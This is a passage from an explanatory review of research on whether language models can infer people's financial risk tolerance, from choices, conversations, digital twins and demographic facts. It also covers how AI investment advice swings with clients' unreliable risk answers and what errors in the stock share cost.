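Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Conv-FinRe*, estimated risk preferences from the choices of real people. Ten participants used a trading simulation based on the actual prices of ten large US companies in August and September 2025. The researchers used 23 decisions from each participant and assumed that people valued a stock as follows:

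Utility = recent return − (weight 1 × variance) − (weight 2 × largest fall)

They measured all three quantities over the previous seven days. They used the logit method to find the two weights that best explained each person's choices, with a penalty that pulled both weights toward zero. Financial experts turned the weights into short descriptions of each person's risk tolerance, and the participants rated how accurate these were. The average rating was 7.8 on a scale from 0 to 9. That is encouraging, but the researchers don't report whether participants would have rated someone else's description just as highly.

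Conv-FinRe is mainly a test of language models. At each step, a model ranked the ten stocks for a participant after seeing an introductory interview, earlier conversations and recent market data. Wang and colleagues scored each ranking in two ways, by how well it served the participant's estimated utility and by whether its top stock was the one the participant had bought. The table shows some of the results.

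| Model | Score for estimated utility (1 is perfect) | Top stock was the participant's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.73 | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.97 | 36% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.94 | 29% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.92 | 50% |
| XuanYuan3-70B (trained on financial texts) | 0.92 | 54% |

Llama scored highest for the participants' estimated utility, while XuanYuan3 best predicted what they bought. Access to earlier conversations raised GPT-5.2's score for estimated utility but lowered those of Qwen2.5 and XuanYuan3. Wang and colleagues conclude that some models identify a person's underlying preferences, while others copy the person's impulsive choices.

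The results can't fully support that distinction. The formula assumes that participants expected the past week's returns to continue. Someone who bought Procter & Gamble after a bad week because she thought it was cheap would seem to be acting against her own preferences, when she only had different expectations about its returns. The researchers also estimated each person's weights from all 23 of her choices, so they judged her choices against a standard partly based on those same choices.

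A model could also score high on estimated utility without inferring anything about the person. It could follow the simulated adviser, whose advice the models saw at every step and which ranked stocks by estimated utility, or it could favor stocks that had recently gone up. Llama's rankings correlated at 0.74 with the utility ranking, 0.73 with a ranking by recent gains, and only 0.17 with one based on the participant's aversion to risk.

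Ten people are also too few to show how often the method works. Even if it had described nine of them correctly, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to almost 100%. All ten chose from the same stocks during the same few weeks, so the results might be quite different in a falling market.

### Simulated customers with known preferences

Researchers can't check an estimate of a real person's risk tolerance against the true value. In *Can an LLM Learn Preferences from Choice Data?*, Kim, Kovach and colleagues (2026) solved this by simulating customers whose preferences they had set. Each customer repeatedly divided $100 between two assets. Only one asset would pay out, and each was equally likely to be the one. The prices changed each time, and the customer could buy more of the cheaper asset for a higher average payoff or accept a lower average payoff to be safer.

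Two numbers, γ and disappointment aversion, determined what a customer chose. γ ranged from 0.2 to 0.95. Disappointment aversion sets how much weight the customer gives the worse of the two outcomes. At zero, both outcomes count equally, as in expected utility. At 0.9, the highest value in the study, the worse outcome gets about 66% of the weight. At −0.9 it gets only 9%, so the choice depends mostly on the better outcome.

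Kim and colleagues showed GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 a table of 1, 5, 25 or 125 of a customer's past choices and asked for recommendations at 25 new sets of prices. When they provided no past choices, GPT-5 maximized the average payoff, as if γ were zero.

For a customer with a γ of 0.45 and slight disappointment aversion, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the ideal after five choices, but did not improve with 125. The extra choices helped it recover higher values of γ, but often not lower ones. It mostly failed to detect disappointment aversion, and its recommendations for the first customer stayed close to those for someone with none. For some customers with a low γ, 125 choices led GPT-5 to recommend nearly equal amounts of both assets at most prices, which was much too cautious.

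Gemini improved mainly for customers with strong disappointment aversion, and its recommendations for many others got worse with more data. Claude improved for most types of customer and recovered both numbers. These comparisons measure how much a model's error shrank between 5 and 125 choices, so a model that was already accurate at 5 could show little improvement.

Still, the choices contained enough information to do better. Kim and colleagues gave the same data to three standard machine-learning methods, which improved more consistently than the language models. An assistant that can run code could therefore pass a table of choices to a statistical program instead of judging the pattern itself. All three language models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better without this help.

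The models' success in this experiment is probably an upper bound on how well they would do with real people. The simulated customers never made a mistake or changed their minds, and they faced the same kind of decision every time. They also knew the exact odds, so the models did not have to separate the customers' preferences from their beliefs about the odds. The values of γ came from laboratory experiments with small prizes and are well below the 1.9 and 3.1 in the Merton example. By Rabin's argument, even a perfect estimate of such a γ might be of little use in deciding what a customer should do with her savings.

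## Can a language model read risk tolerance from conversation and personal data?

A language model can record fairly well what a user tells it about risk, but it has shown little ability to infer her risk tolerance from other facts about her. Its guesses tend to match the average person's risk tolerance, or a stereotype of someone her age and sex.

An assistant could use a model to assess the woman with $80,000 in three ways. It could ask her about risk and summarize her answers. It could predict her attitude from stored facts, such as her age, her job and her answers to unrelated questions. Or it could look for clues in remarks she made for other reasons, such as a complaint about a friend who drives too fast.

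### What would count as success

An estimate of a user's risk tolerance is useful only if it is more accurate than both the average for everyone and the average for people of the same age, sex and income, since neither requires a conversation. A sensible standard for a very good estimate is that it matches the user's answers today about as closely as their own answers in a few weeks would.

Researchers usually report accuracy, correlation or both. Accuracy is 1 minus the average error divided by the range of the scale. If a model predicts 6 and the user answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7, the error is one sixth of the range and the accuracy is 83%. Correlation shows whether the model puts people in the right order.

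High accuracy can be almost meaningless. Suppose answers to the 0–10 question follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2, and people's answers on two occasions correlate at 0.61.

| Source of the prediction | Accuracy | Correlation with the person's answer |
|---|---|---|
| A random number from 0 to 10 | about 70% | 0 |
| The number 5 for everyone | 84% | none |
| Information that correlates with the answer at 0.2 | 84% | 0.2 |
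| The person's own answer on another day | 86% | 0.61 |

A program that predicts 5 for everyone, using no information about individual users, is 98% as accurate as people's own earlier answers. A high accuracy score therefore doesn't show that a model can distinguish cautious users from risk-tolerant ones. Correlation does measure this but, like the retest correlation, it would not reveal a model that rated every user three points too high.

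### Asking the user

If a user rates her risk tolerance as 6 out of 10, the model only has to record it, and the result is as reliable as any other self-rating. The task is harder when she doesn't know the vocabulary or hasn't decided what she wants.

Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?* They recruited 64 people at a university and analyzed the results of 60. Each participant read a short description of an investor and played that investor in a conversation with Llama-3.1 8B, a small open model. The description conveyed three investment preferences without listing them. The model asked questions, typically for about five minutes, and then summarized the investor's preferences. A financial expert also interviewed three participants for each type of investor. The table shows the share of preferences that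 the model and the expert each identified correctly.

| Investor | Expert | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, likes healthcare companies | 78% | 78% |
| Cautious, wants regular dividends | 89% | 82% |
| Takes risks, looks for undervalued companies | 89% | 53% |
| Average | 85% | 70% |

Random guessing would score 50%, so the model inferred almost nothing about the risk-taker's preferences. Those preferences concerned things like industry and type of stock, so the score doesn't mean that the model mistook a bold person for a timid one. Some participants also gave wrong answers because they confused growth stocks with value stocks, or cyclical companies (whose profits rise and fall with the economy) with steadier ones. The expert did much better, though nine interviews allow only a rough estimate of the difference.

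The model also made up preferences, especially when a client was unsure or inconsistent. One client was interested in companies that sell non-essential goods but wanted to avoid cyclical stocks, even though demand for such goods depends heavily on the economy. In cases like this, the model's summary could replace what the client had said with something that fit the rest of the conversation. It would be better for the model to point out the conflict and ask which preference matters more.

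Each participant then discussed four stocks with the model and ranked them. When the model had no client profile, the participants' rankings correlated with an expert's at only 0.11. The correlation rose to 0.48 when the profile was mostly right, but fell to −0.23 when it was mostly wrong. The negative figure comes from few conversations, but it suggests that a bad profile can be worse than none.

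Participants barely noticed the difference between the advisers, rating the personalized one 5.72 on a 7-point scale for understanding their needs and the one without a profile 5.76. In a second comparison, participants were more willing to use an extroverted adviser than a conscientious one (5.46 versus 4.89), although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted one.

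People investing their own money might notice unsuitable advice sooner than people playing a role. Today's models are also far more capable than Llama-3.1 8B and would probably invent fewer preferences. But users who can't tell good advice from bad are unlikely to correct the remaining mistakes.

### Rating a written description

If a client has already described herself, the model only has to interpret the description. In *How good are LLMs in risk profiling?*, Hens and Nordlie (2024) gave ChatGPT-4 and Google's Bard ten short client descriptions covering finances, goals, experience and attitude to risk. In the fall of 2023, each chatbot rated every client 16 times on a scale from 1 to 5. Nearly 50 bankers at a Swiss bank rated the same clients.

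ChatGPT's average rating differed significantly from the bankers' for four of the ten clients, and Bard's for two. Most of the differences were smaller than one point. The largest concerned a client whom both chatbots rated 4.4 on average and the bankers 3.2. Hens and Nordlie assumed that each extra point would put another 25% of a client's money in stocks, so this client would hold 85% in stocks instead of 55%. They estimated that the chatbots' errors would cost the typical client the equivalent of a little over 0.1% in returns a year. The worst single rating, by Bard, would cost 3.12%.

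These estimates assume that the bankers were right on average. The bankers disagreed widely, and for two clients their ratings ranged from 1 to 5. ChatGPT was more consistent than the bankers, but consistent answers can still be wrong. The clients were hypothetical, so nobody could check the ratings against their measured risk tolerance. The chatbots' instructions also referred to the client's "possibility to take risk," which could mean either capacity or tolerance.

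The chatbots' explanations were less convincing than their ratings. They relied on general rules, such as young people having more time to recover from losses, and often missed details about the client. Bard wrote that an engineering student was willing to invest in cryptocurrencies, although the description did not mention this.

Chawla, Bhutada and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI for Finance*, found bigger errors in tests on 1,720 invented profiles. On a scale from −14 to 28, models including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated the least risk-tolerant profiles 7 to 13 points too high on average. Their average ratings for the most risk-tolerant profiles were within about one point of the target.

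The researchers set the targets with a formula that added points for being under 30 or earning more than $100,000 and subtracted points for having dependents or large debts. Most of the formula measures risk capacity, so a model could miss the target and still be right about how much risk the person wants. The misses therefore don't necessarily mean that the models would push cautious people into risky investments.

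### Predicting answers from other answers

An assistant may have hundreds of facts about its user without having asked her about risk. Researchers have studied whether such facts are enough by building digital twins, language models given one person's data and prompted to answer as that person would.

For *Twin-2K-500* (2025), Toubia, Gui and colleagues surveyed 2,058 US adults, who spent an average of 2.4 hours answering about 500 questions on their background, personality, reasoning and economic preferences. They held back the answers to a pricing survey and 16 classic experiments on judgment and choice, gave GPT-4.1-mini the rest, and had it predict the missing answers. Participants later repeated the held-back tasks, which showed how consistent their answers were.

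The twins predicted participants' answers with 71.7% accuracy. When participants answered the same questions again, they matched their first answers with 81.7% accuracy, so the twins were about 88% as accurate as the people themselves. But random answers would have been 59.2% accurate, so the twins' improvement over chance was only 56% as large as the participants'. Toubia and colleagues did not test whether a twin that knew only a person's demographics would have done as well.

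Peng, Gui and colleagues made that comparison in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). They invited the same participants to 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as how willing they were to share an article or apply for a job. GPT-4.1 then predicted each person's answers.

| Information given to the model | Accuracy | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |
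| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| (Random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |

The correlation was above zero even when the model was given no information about the person, because participants sometimes saw different versions of a question and the model's predictions could vary with the wording.

The table shows how a twin can be more than 70% accurate and still have a correlation of only 0.197 with its human. Most of the accuracy comes from predicting how people in general answer, while the correlation measures how well the twin predicts differences between people. A correlation of 0.197 accounts for about 4% of the variance between people.

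Extra information can also improve the correlation without improving accuracy. In an example from Peng and colleagues, two people with similar demographics rate themselves 2 and 4. A model that has only their demographics predicts 3 for both and is off by one point each time. With their full data, it predicts 3 and 5, which puts them in the right order but is still off by one point each time.

Peng and colleagues also found that the twins were too much alike. The twins' answers varied less than people's did for 154 of the 164 outcomes, and on average were closer to the answers of a model with no personal data than to those of the real people. An assistant with the same flaw would give moderate advice to both very cautious and very bold users. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not solve the problem, and the best correlation from any version was 0.23.

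### What the twins did with risky choices

Toubia and colleagues did not test whether twins could predict a standard measure of risk tolerance. Participants made choices that yield estimates of γ and loss aversion, but these were part of the information the twins received. Some of the held-back tasks did involve risk.

One task was the Allais problem, in which people choose between a safer option and a riskier one with a larger prize. People were split, but every twin took the safer option. Another task offered a vaccine that had a 5% chance of killing the recipient but prevented a flu that killed 10% of those who caught it. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of twins. The twins made nearly the same decisions as one another, even though each had its human's answers to several gambles.

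*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12 of the experiments. One describes a choice between a safe and a risky option in terms of either gains or losses, and people tend to take more risk when the wording mentions losses. The twins reproduced this average effect well (0.94 standard deviations, compared with 0.76 for people). But among people who saw the same wording, the correlation between the twins' answers and the people's own answers was just 0.003. The median correlation across the experiments was about 0.03.

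Some of this weakness comes from random error in people's answers. But even if these choices were as noisy as the behavioral measures discussed earlier, a perfect twin could reach a correlation of about 0.5.

### A more successful set of twins

Twins can do much better on other questions. In *Synthetic Personalities*, Kinzinger and Hartmann (2026) built twins of 500 people from the German household survey behind the 0–10 question. They gave three open models up to 728 of each person's answers, plus 38 demographic facts, and tested the models on 183 other questions. Gemma 4 had the highest accuracy, at 78.8%, and Qwen 3 had the highest correlation, at 0.59. Demographic facts alone gave correlations of about 0.25 to 0.36.

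These twins clearly beat a demographic guess, so personal data can be informative. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey has more information that distinguishes people than the American one does. The choice of test questions probably mattered too. The researchers drew them at random from the same survey, which mostly asks about topics such as work, housing, migration and income. Many of the answers are likely to be related. For example, someone's rent helps predict the size of their apartment.

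Only about 4% of the test questions concerned attitudes, values or personality, and Kinzinger and Hartmann report no separate result for risk. The survey has long included the 0–10 question, so researchers could withhold the answers to it and measure how well the twins predict them.

### Guessing from age and sex

Demographics can dominate a model's estimate when it has little useful information about a person. Peng and colleagues built digital twins from over 500 of each person's answers, but the twins still responded more like twins built from demographics alone than like the real people.

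Liu, Yang and Tam (2025) measured this effect for risk in *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*. They had one model write 400 short biographies, half of men and half of women, and asked another, Llama-3-8B, whether each person was risk-loving, risk-neutral or risk-averse as an investor. Llama-3-8B classified 94.5% of the women as risk-averse, compared with 24.5% of the men. It also classified 72% of people in their fifties as risk-averse, compared with 54% of those in their twenties. Another small model, OLMo-2-7B, gave similar results.

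Liu and colleagues point out that the pattern agrees with research showing that women and older people are more cautious on average. But the labels show a larger gap between men and women than that research does. If risk tolerance follows a bell curve of the same width for both sexes, the labels imply that the average man is about 2.3 standard deviations bolder than the average woman, which is roughly as large as the difference in height between men and women. The biographies may contain stereotypes, for instance by giving men riskier hobbies, so the labels may not depend on sex alone. But a model that behaved this way would very probably label the woman with $80,000 as cautious without any other information about her.

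The stereotype weakened or disappeared when the researchers changed the question. With $10 to divide between stocks and government bonds, Llama put an average of $6.33 in stocks when playing a man and $5.11 when playing a woman. When it chose between gambles and sure amounts, its answers implied almost the same preferences for men and women. A woman could therefore seem timid or average depending on how the assistant's developers worded their question to the model.

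Training can also reinforce the stereotype. Liu and colleagues tried to make models better match each person's risk preference, but they used a model's own labels from the first task as the correct answers. A model trained this way would learn to treat nearly all women as risk-averse, and it would score better for doing so on a test that used the same labels.

Real demographic differences are too small to justify such confident labels. At the rate of decline in the German survey, a typical 52-year-old would rate herself about half a point lower than a 22-year-old. Personal details also explained little of the Alcoa employees' insurance choices. An assistant could use demographics to adjust its first guess slightly, but anything the user says about risk should quickly outweigh demographics.

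### Guessing from nationality and language

Models can also misjudge whole populations. In *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2025) used lottery choices from 1,307 people in four cities. They told GPT-4o and o1-mini each person's age, sex, education, income and city, and had the models face the same choices. The table shows the average γ implied by the choices.

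| City | Real people | GPT-4o | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 0.42 | 1.39 | 0.64 |
| Hong Kong | 0.77 | 1.62 | 0.51 |
| Dhaka | 0.31 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Nanjing | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

GPT-4o was too cautious in every city, and o1-mini was in every city except Hong Kong. The average γ in Sydney implies that the even chance of $50,000 or $100,000 is worth about $73,200, while GPT-4o's γ implies $69,100.

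When Song and colleagues also tried Chinese instructions for Hong Kong and Nanjing, the models' estimates moved further from those of the real people. For Nanjing, GPT-4o's γ rose from 0.36 to 0.95, while the real figure was 0.13. An assistant might therefore judge a bilingual user's risk tolerance differently depending on which language she writes in. The study compared averages, so it doesn't show whether either model could tell a bold person in Nanjing from a cautious one.

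Nationality made less difference when Chawla and colleagues attached the same financial profiles to different names and countries. For profiles with medium risk tolerance, GPT-4o's average score ranged from 10.7 for China to 12.3 for Nigeria, on a scale that spans 42 points. The gap is small, but where people live is not a good reason to give them different scores when their finances and goals are identical.

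### Remarks made for other purposes

For an assistant with a long memory, the most tempting evidence of a user's risk tolerance is what she has said about other subjects. She might never have discussed her attitude to risk but may have mentioned quitting a job without another lined up, or buying insurance for a cheap phone.

Readers in Arslan and colleagues' study learned a little about people's risk tolerance from what they wrote. But the writers were explaining how they had rated their own risk tolerance, so their texts were far more relevant than most chats with an assistant.

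Long interviews seem to contain more information. Kinzinger and Hartmann describe a study by Park and others (2026) that built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. On a general social survey, these twins predicted people's answers 83% as accurately as the people themselves did when they took the survey again, compared with 74% for twins based on demographics. On economic games, one version of the twins scored only 66%. The interviewer also asked planned questions about each person's life, whereas a chat history may consist mostly of requests for recipes and help with spreadsheets.

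The closest test using casual writing measured personality rather than risk tolerance. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026) gave four models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had the models fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. The models also filled it in without seeing any posts.

The posts helped for some traits and models but not consistently. For openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4's average error fell from 0.58 points without the posts to 0.50 with them. But two smaller models had an average error of 0.47 without the posts, because their default answers happened to be close to those of most people in the sample.

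Errors also varied widely between people. GPT-4's error was about 0.2 points for the quarter of people most open to experience and 1.1 points for the quarter least open. More text did not consistently reduce the models' errors. If errors in inferring risk tolerance vary in the same way, a model could look accurate on average while misjudging unusually cautious users, who have the most to lose from advice meant for someone bolder.

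However, the models in this test were old or small, and people had written only about 900 words on average. An assistant may have hundreds of times as much text, including detailed discussions of real decisions. That could improve its estimates, but it could also give it more chances to mistake the effects of someone's circumstances for risk tolerance. For example, the woman who quit her job without another lined up may have done so because her mother was dying.

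None of the studies discussed here estimated risk tolerance from people's real chat histories and compared the results with a validated measure. Researchers could do this by recruiting volunteers to share their histories, giving them a validated questionnaire twice, and checking whether a model's estimates are more accurate than the population average and a guess based on demographics. An assistant may form an impression of the woman's risk tolerance from a year of chats, but without such a test, nobody knows how often impressions like that are right.

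## How does AI investment advice use the client's risk answer, and what does an error cost?

Language models base most of a client's recommended stock share on how much risk she says she is willing to take. If she answers differently on another day, the amount they recommend putting in stocks typically changes by a quarter to a third of her savings. An error of 25 percentage points in the stock share costs about 0.4% of wealth a year by the standard formula. The cost rises with the square of the error, and it can be much higher for a client who sells in a crash.

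### Which facts drive the recommendation

Ross and Lo (2026), in *One Size Fits None*, examined which facts about a client shape a model's advice. They invented 1,000 clients aged 25 to 75, who differed in income, savings, debt, family, investment experience, time horizon and stated risk tolerance. They made these traits almost unrelated to one another so they could separate their effects. Among real clients, older people tend to have more savings, so it can be hard to tell whether an adviser is responding to age or money.

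Four OpenAI models divided each client's money among 20 investment products. Ross and Lo then fitted simpler statistical models to predict these recommendations from the clients' traits, and measured how much each trait contributed to the predictions. For GPT-4o, the simpler model explained 88% of the variation in recommended stock holdings, so it approximated GPT-4o's stock recommendations well.

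| Model | Weight of stated risk tolerance in predicting the stock share | Same, when the model had to search the web first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55% | 51% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54% | 63% |

Age and time horizon mattered much less for most of the models, and income hardly mattered at all. The models did use other facts for some products. For example, GPT-5.4's cash recommendations depended most on how much money the client could easily access.

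The exact percentages depend partly on the mix of invented clients. Ross and Lo spread these clients evenly over four levels of risk tolerance, from conservative to aggressive, but most real people choose the cautious end of such scales. If the clients' risk tolerance had varied less, it would have explained less of the difference in advice.

Fieberg, Hornuf and colleagues (2025), in *Using Large Language Models for Financial Advice*, viewed similar behavior more favorably. They asked 32 models to recommend portfolios for 64 investor profiles and found that the advice was generally suitable. Larger models responded more to the investor's characteristics than smaller ones, and the portfolios would have performed about as well in the past as professionally managed ones. But the profiles differed in risk preference, home country, interest in sustainability, gender and investment experience,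 not in income or savings. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether the models would detect that a client couldn't afford a loss.

Portfolio theory gives some support to the favorable view. Merton's rule uses only one fact about the investor, her risk aversion γ, so an adviser following it would also give risk tolerance all the weight. But the rule assumes that the adviser knows γ and that the investor has no other income, debts or deadlines. A client's own rating of her risk tolerance is only a rough guide to γ. Ross and Lo also object that models relying on this rating neglect risk capacity, which the law also requires advisers to consider.

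Evidence from other countries supports that objection. *One Advisor for the Whole World?*, a working paper from the Frankfurt research institute SAFE, gave leading models the same portfolio problem in 21 countries, in each country's language. It reports that the models did not account for a household's assets and debts even when the prompt stated them. If the woman with $80,000 calls herself bold but needs the money in eighteen months, a model could give too much weight to her boldness and too little to the deadline.

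### The same client, asked twice

Relying on one answer matters more because people's answers often change. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Same Person, Different Advice*, measured how much the advice changes when the answer does. They used the Survey of Consumer Finances, a large US survey that interviewed the same households in 2007 and 2009. Both times, people chose one of four statements, ranging from refusing any financial risk to taking substantial risks for substantial returns. Among the 3,712 households where the same person answered twice, 41% chose a different statement the second time. The correlation between the two answers was 0.47.

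The researchers then drew 800 of these households and gave seven language models two descriptions of each. Both descriptions listed the person's age, education, income, net worth and financial assets as of 2007. They differed only in the answer to the risk question, which came from 2007 in one and 2009 in the other. The models replied with the percentage of financial assets the person should hold in stocks.

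The table shows the average swing in percentage points. For comparison, the last column shows how much the advice varied when the researchers sent the same prompt twice.

| Model | Swing, all households | Swing where the answer changed | Same prompt sent twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 10.5 | 24.1 | 1.0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 12.9 | 27.4 | 2.8 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.8 | 32.2 | 1.0 |
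| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 14.9 | 35.1 | 0.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.3 | 34.7 | 1.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 15.3 | 34.9 | 1.7 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 16.3 | 34.3 | 4.2 |

For a client with $80,000 whose answer changes, the recommended amount in stocks would change by roughly $19,000 to $28,000. Very little of this change comes from randomness in the models. Three rewordings of the prompt, including one that told the model to act in the client's best interest, changed the average swing by no more than 2.5 points for any model.

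The 2008 crash fell between the two interviews, so some people may really have become more cautious, or even bolder. But the average answer barely changed. Bakshi and colleagues also used the financial risk ratings of 171 people from the Basel–Berlin study, who answered twice, six months apart, with no crisis in between. Of these, 36% changed their rating by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 10. The resulting average swing was 11 to 18 points, about as large as the swing over the two years that included the crash.

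The researchers described another 100 households to the models eleven times each, once with every possible risk answer from 0 to 10. Each extra point in the answer raised the recommended stock share by 5.3 to 7.8 percentage points on average. At an answer of 0, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash recommended no stocks for any of the 100 households, whatever their age or wealth.

At these rates, the woman's drop from 6 in March to 4 in September would lower the recommended amount in stocks by about $8,500 to $12,500, even if the drop was only random error.

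Real investors' portfolios vary much less with their risk answers than the models' advice does. Among households, a one-level difference in answers to the four-statement question went with a 10.4-point difference in the share held in stocks, after adjusting for the other facts about them. The models' recommended stock share changed by 19.5 to 28.5 points per level. That doesn't prove the models are wrong, because many households leave their portfolios alone for years, whatever their attitude to risk.

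The audit tested single replies to short descriptions. In a longer conversation, an assistant might ask about a surprising answer before recommending anything, or it might give the latest answer even more weight.

### Whose advice changes most

Younger clients got the least stable advice. The average swing across the seven models was 20.4 points for clients under 40, 13.6 for those aged 40 to 59, and 10.0 for those 60 and over.

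This was partly because younger people changed their answers more often. In the survey, 53% of those under 40 did so, compared with 34% of those 60 and over. The models also responded more strongly to younger clients' answers. Each point on the 0–10 scale changed the recommended stock share by 8.4 percentage points for clients under 40, but by 5.2 for those 60 and over. When clients gave the most risk-tolerant answer, the models recommended an average of 55% in stocks for older clients and 85% for younger ones, so their advice to older clients could vary less.

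Households in the bottom third of net worth had an average swing of 17.1 points, compared with 11.2 for the top third. Most of this gap seems to come from age, since the poorer households were also younger. Once Bakshi and colleagues adjusted for age, income and education, they could no longer detect an effect of wealth. But they excluded households with less than $5,000 in financial assets, so the results don't cover the people with the least to invest.

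A large swing in the recommended portfolio does not necessarily do the client much harm. A young client can often take more investment risk because she has decades of earnings ahead of her. But if her attitude to risk hasn't changed, she has no reason to want a portfolio very different from the model's last recommendation.

### How much weight the answer deserves

An adviser shouldn't ignore a noisy answer, but should combine it with what the other facts suggest. In 1927 the statistician Truman Kelley worked out how to weigh a noisy score against an average. Bakshi and colleagues used a version that replaces the overall average with a prediction for people like the client:

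Best estimate of attitude = prediction + λ × (answer − prediction)

The prediction is the answer that people of the client's age, income, education and wealth typically give. The weight λ (lambda) ranges from 0, where the adviser ignores the client's own answer, to 1, where the adviser takes it at face value.

To find λ, divide the variance in people's answers into 100 parts. With a reliability (ρ) of 0.47, 47 parts reflect real differences in attitude and the other 53 are random error. The known facts predict 21 parts, all of them real, because facts such as age can't predict random error. That leaves 79 parts that the facts don't predict, made up of 26 real parts and 53 of error. So when a client's answer differs from the prediction, on average only 26/79, or about a third, of the difference reflects her attitude. In general:

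λ = (ρ − R²) / (1 − R²) = (0.47 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.33

Here R² is the share of the variance in answers that the facts predict.

Suppose the four statements score from 1 (no financial risk) to 4 (substantial risk), and people like the woman with $80,000 average 2. If she chooses level 3, the best estimate of her attitude is 2.33. If she chooses level 1, it is 1.67. These answers are two levels apart, but the estimates differ by only two thirds of a level.

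The weight on her answer, λ, depends on what else the adviser knows about her. If those facts predicted nothing, λ would equal the reliability, 0.47, and the adviser would combine her answer with the average for everyone. The better the facts predict her attitude, the less weight her answer gets. This can seem unfair to a client who really is much bolder than other women of her age and income, because Kelley's estimate will make her look more ordinary than she is. The estimate minimizes the average squared error over many clients, but it doesn't show which of them answered accurately.

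### Do the models overreact?

Bakshi and colleagues estimate that the models' advice moved 2.4 to 3.3 times as much as it should have, given how reliable the answers were. For this estimate, they needed to know how far each model would move its advice if a client's attitude had definitely changed by one level. They couldn't observe that, so they added a sentence to the prompt saying that answers to the risk question were very reliable, and used how far the advice moved with this prompt as the standard.

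Without the sentence, five of the models reacted 96% to 100% as strongly as they did with it, Claude Haiku 5.5 reacted 89% as strongly, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 77%. By Kelley's estimate, an ordinary answer should have moved the advice only 33% as much as a perfectly reliable one. The models therefore overreacted by a factor of 2.3 (77% / 33%) to about 3 (100% / 33%). The published figures differ slightly because the researchers calculated them from the advice each household received.

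The estimate therefore depends heavily on λ, which depends on how reliable the answers are. Bakshi and colleagues used the two-year retest correlation, which counts every real change of attitude between 2007 and 2009 as error. If some attitudes did change, the reliability of the answers was higher than 0.47 and the models overreacted less, by the amounts shown in the next table.

| Assumed reliability | Weight the answer deserves (λ) | Overreaction, lowest to highest model |
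|---|---|---|
| 0.47 (two-year retest) | 0.33 | 2.4 to 3.3 times |
| 0.57 (Basel and Berlin, six months) | 0.46 | 1.8 to 2.4 times |
| 0.60 | 0.49 | 1.6 to 2.2 times |
| 0.68 (average self-rating in Basel and Berlin) | 0.59 | 1.4 to 1.8 times |
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.1 to 1.5 times |

Bagaïni and colleagues estimated an average reliability of 0.61 for self-ratings, so "about twice" is probably a better estimate than "about three times." Bakshi and colleagues know of no retest of a single risk question with a reliability as high as 0.80. Even at that level, six of the seven models would overreact, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 would react by roughly the right amount.

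The calculation also requires the random error in people's answers to be unrelated to their attitudes and circumstances, and the advice to change by about the same amount for each step on the scale. The hardest assumption to check is that the sentence about reliability had the intended effect. The overreaction would be smaller than the table suggests if a model already allowed for error in the answers and ignored the sentence, and larger if it took the sentence as an instruction to give the answer extra weight. Some of the models did respond less to the answer when told it was unreliable, so they can use such information, but that doesn't show how they interpreted being told it was reliable.

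Whichever reliability is right, the swings themselves are direct measurements. Only the claim that they are too large rests on these assumptions.

### What a wrong stock share costs

The theory behind Merton's rule also puts a price on getting the stock share wrong. It values a portfolio by the sure annual return that the investor would accept in exchange for it:

Value = safe return + (share × excess return) − ½ × γ × variance × share²

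The second term is the extra return she expects from stocks, and the last is what she would pay to avoid the risk. The risk term grows with the square of the share, so beyond some point additional stocks add more risk than they are worth to her. That point is the share given by Merton's rule. Subtracting the value of any other share from the value of the best one leaves a simple formula:

Annual loss = ½ × γ × variance × (error in stock share)²

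If stocks have an expected excess return of 5% and a volatility of 18%, the best stock share for a woman whose γ is 4 is 39%. That portfolio is worth about 0.96% a year more to her than a savings account. If an adviser puts her in 64% stocks, the added risk more than offsets the higher expected return, and the portfolio is worth about 0.55% a year more than savings. The 25-point error costs her about 0.4% a year, as would an error of 25 points in the cautious direction.

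| Error in stock share | Annual loss, share of wealth | On $80,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 0.06% | $52 |
| 25 points | 0.4% | $324 |
| 35 points | 0.8% | $635 |
| 50 points | 1.6% | $1,296 |

An error two and a half times as large as another costs the client more than six times as much, so the average error can understate the average loss. Suppose an adviser is exactly right for 58 clients out of 100 and off by 33 points for the other 42. The average error is 14 points. If the adviser were off by 14 points for every client, each would lose 0.13% a year. But the actual loss averages 0.30% a year across all 100 clients, and the 42 bear all of it.

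The swing between two recommendations doesn't show how wrong either one is, because nobody knows which of the client's two answers was closer to the truth. If the recommendations are 25 points apart and the best share is halfway between them, each is off by 12.5 points and costs the client 0.1% a year. If one of them is right, the other is off by the full 25 points and costs 0.4% a year.

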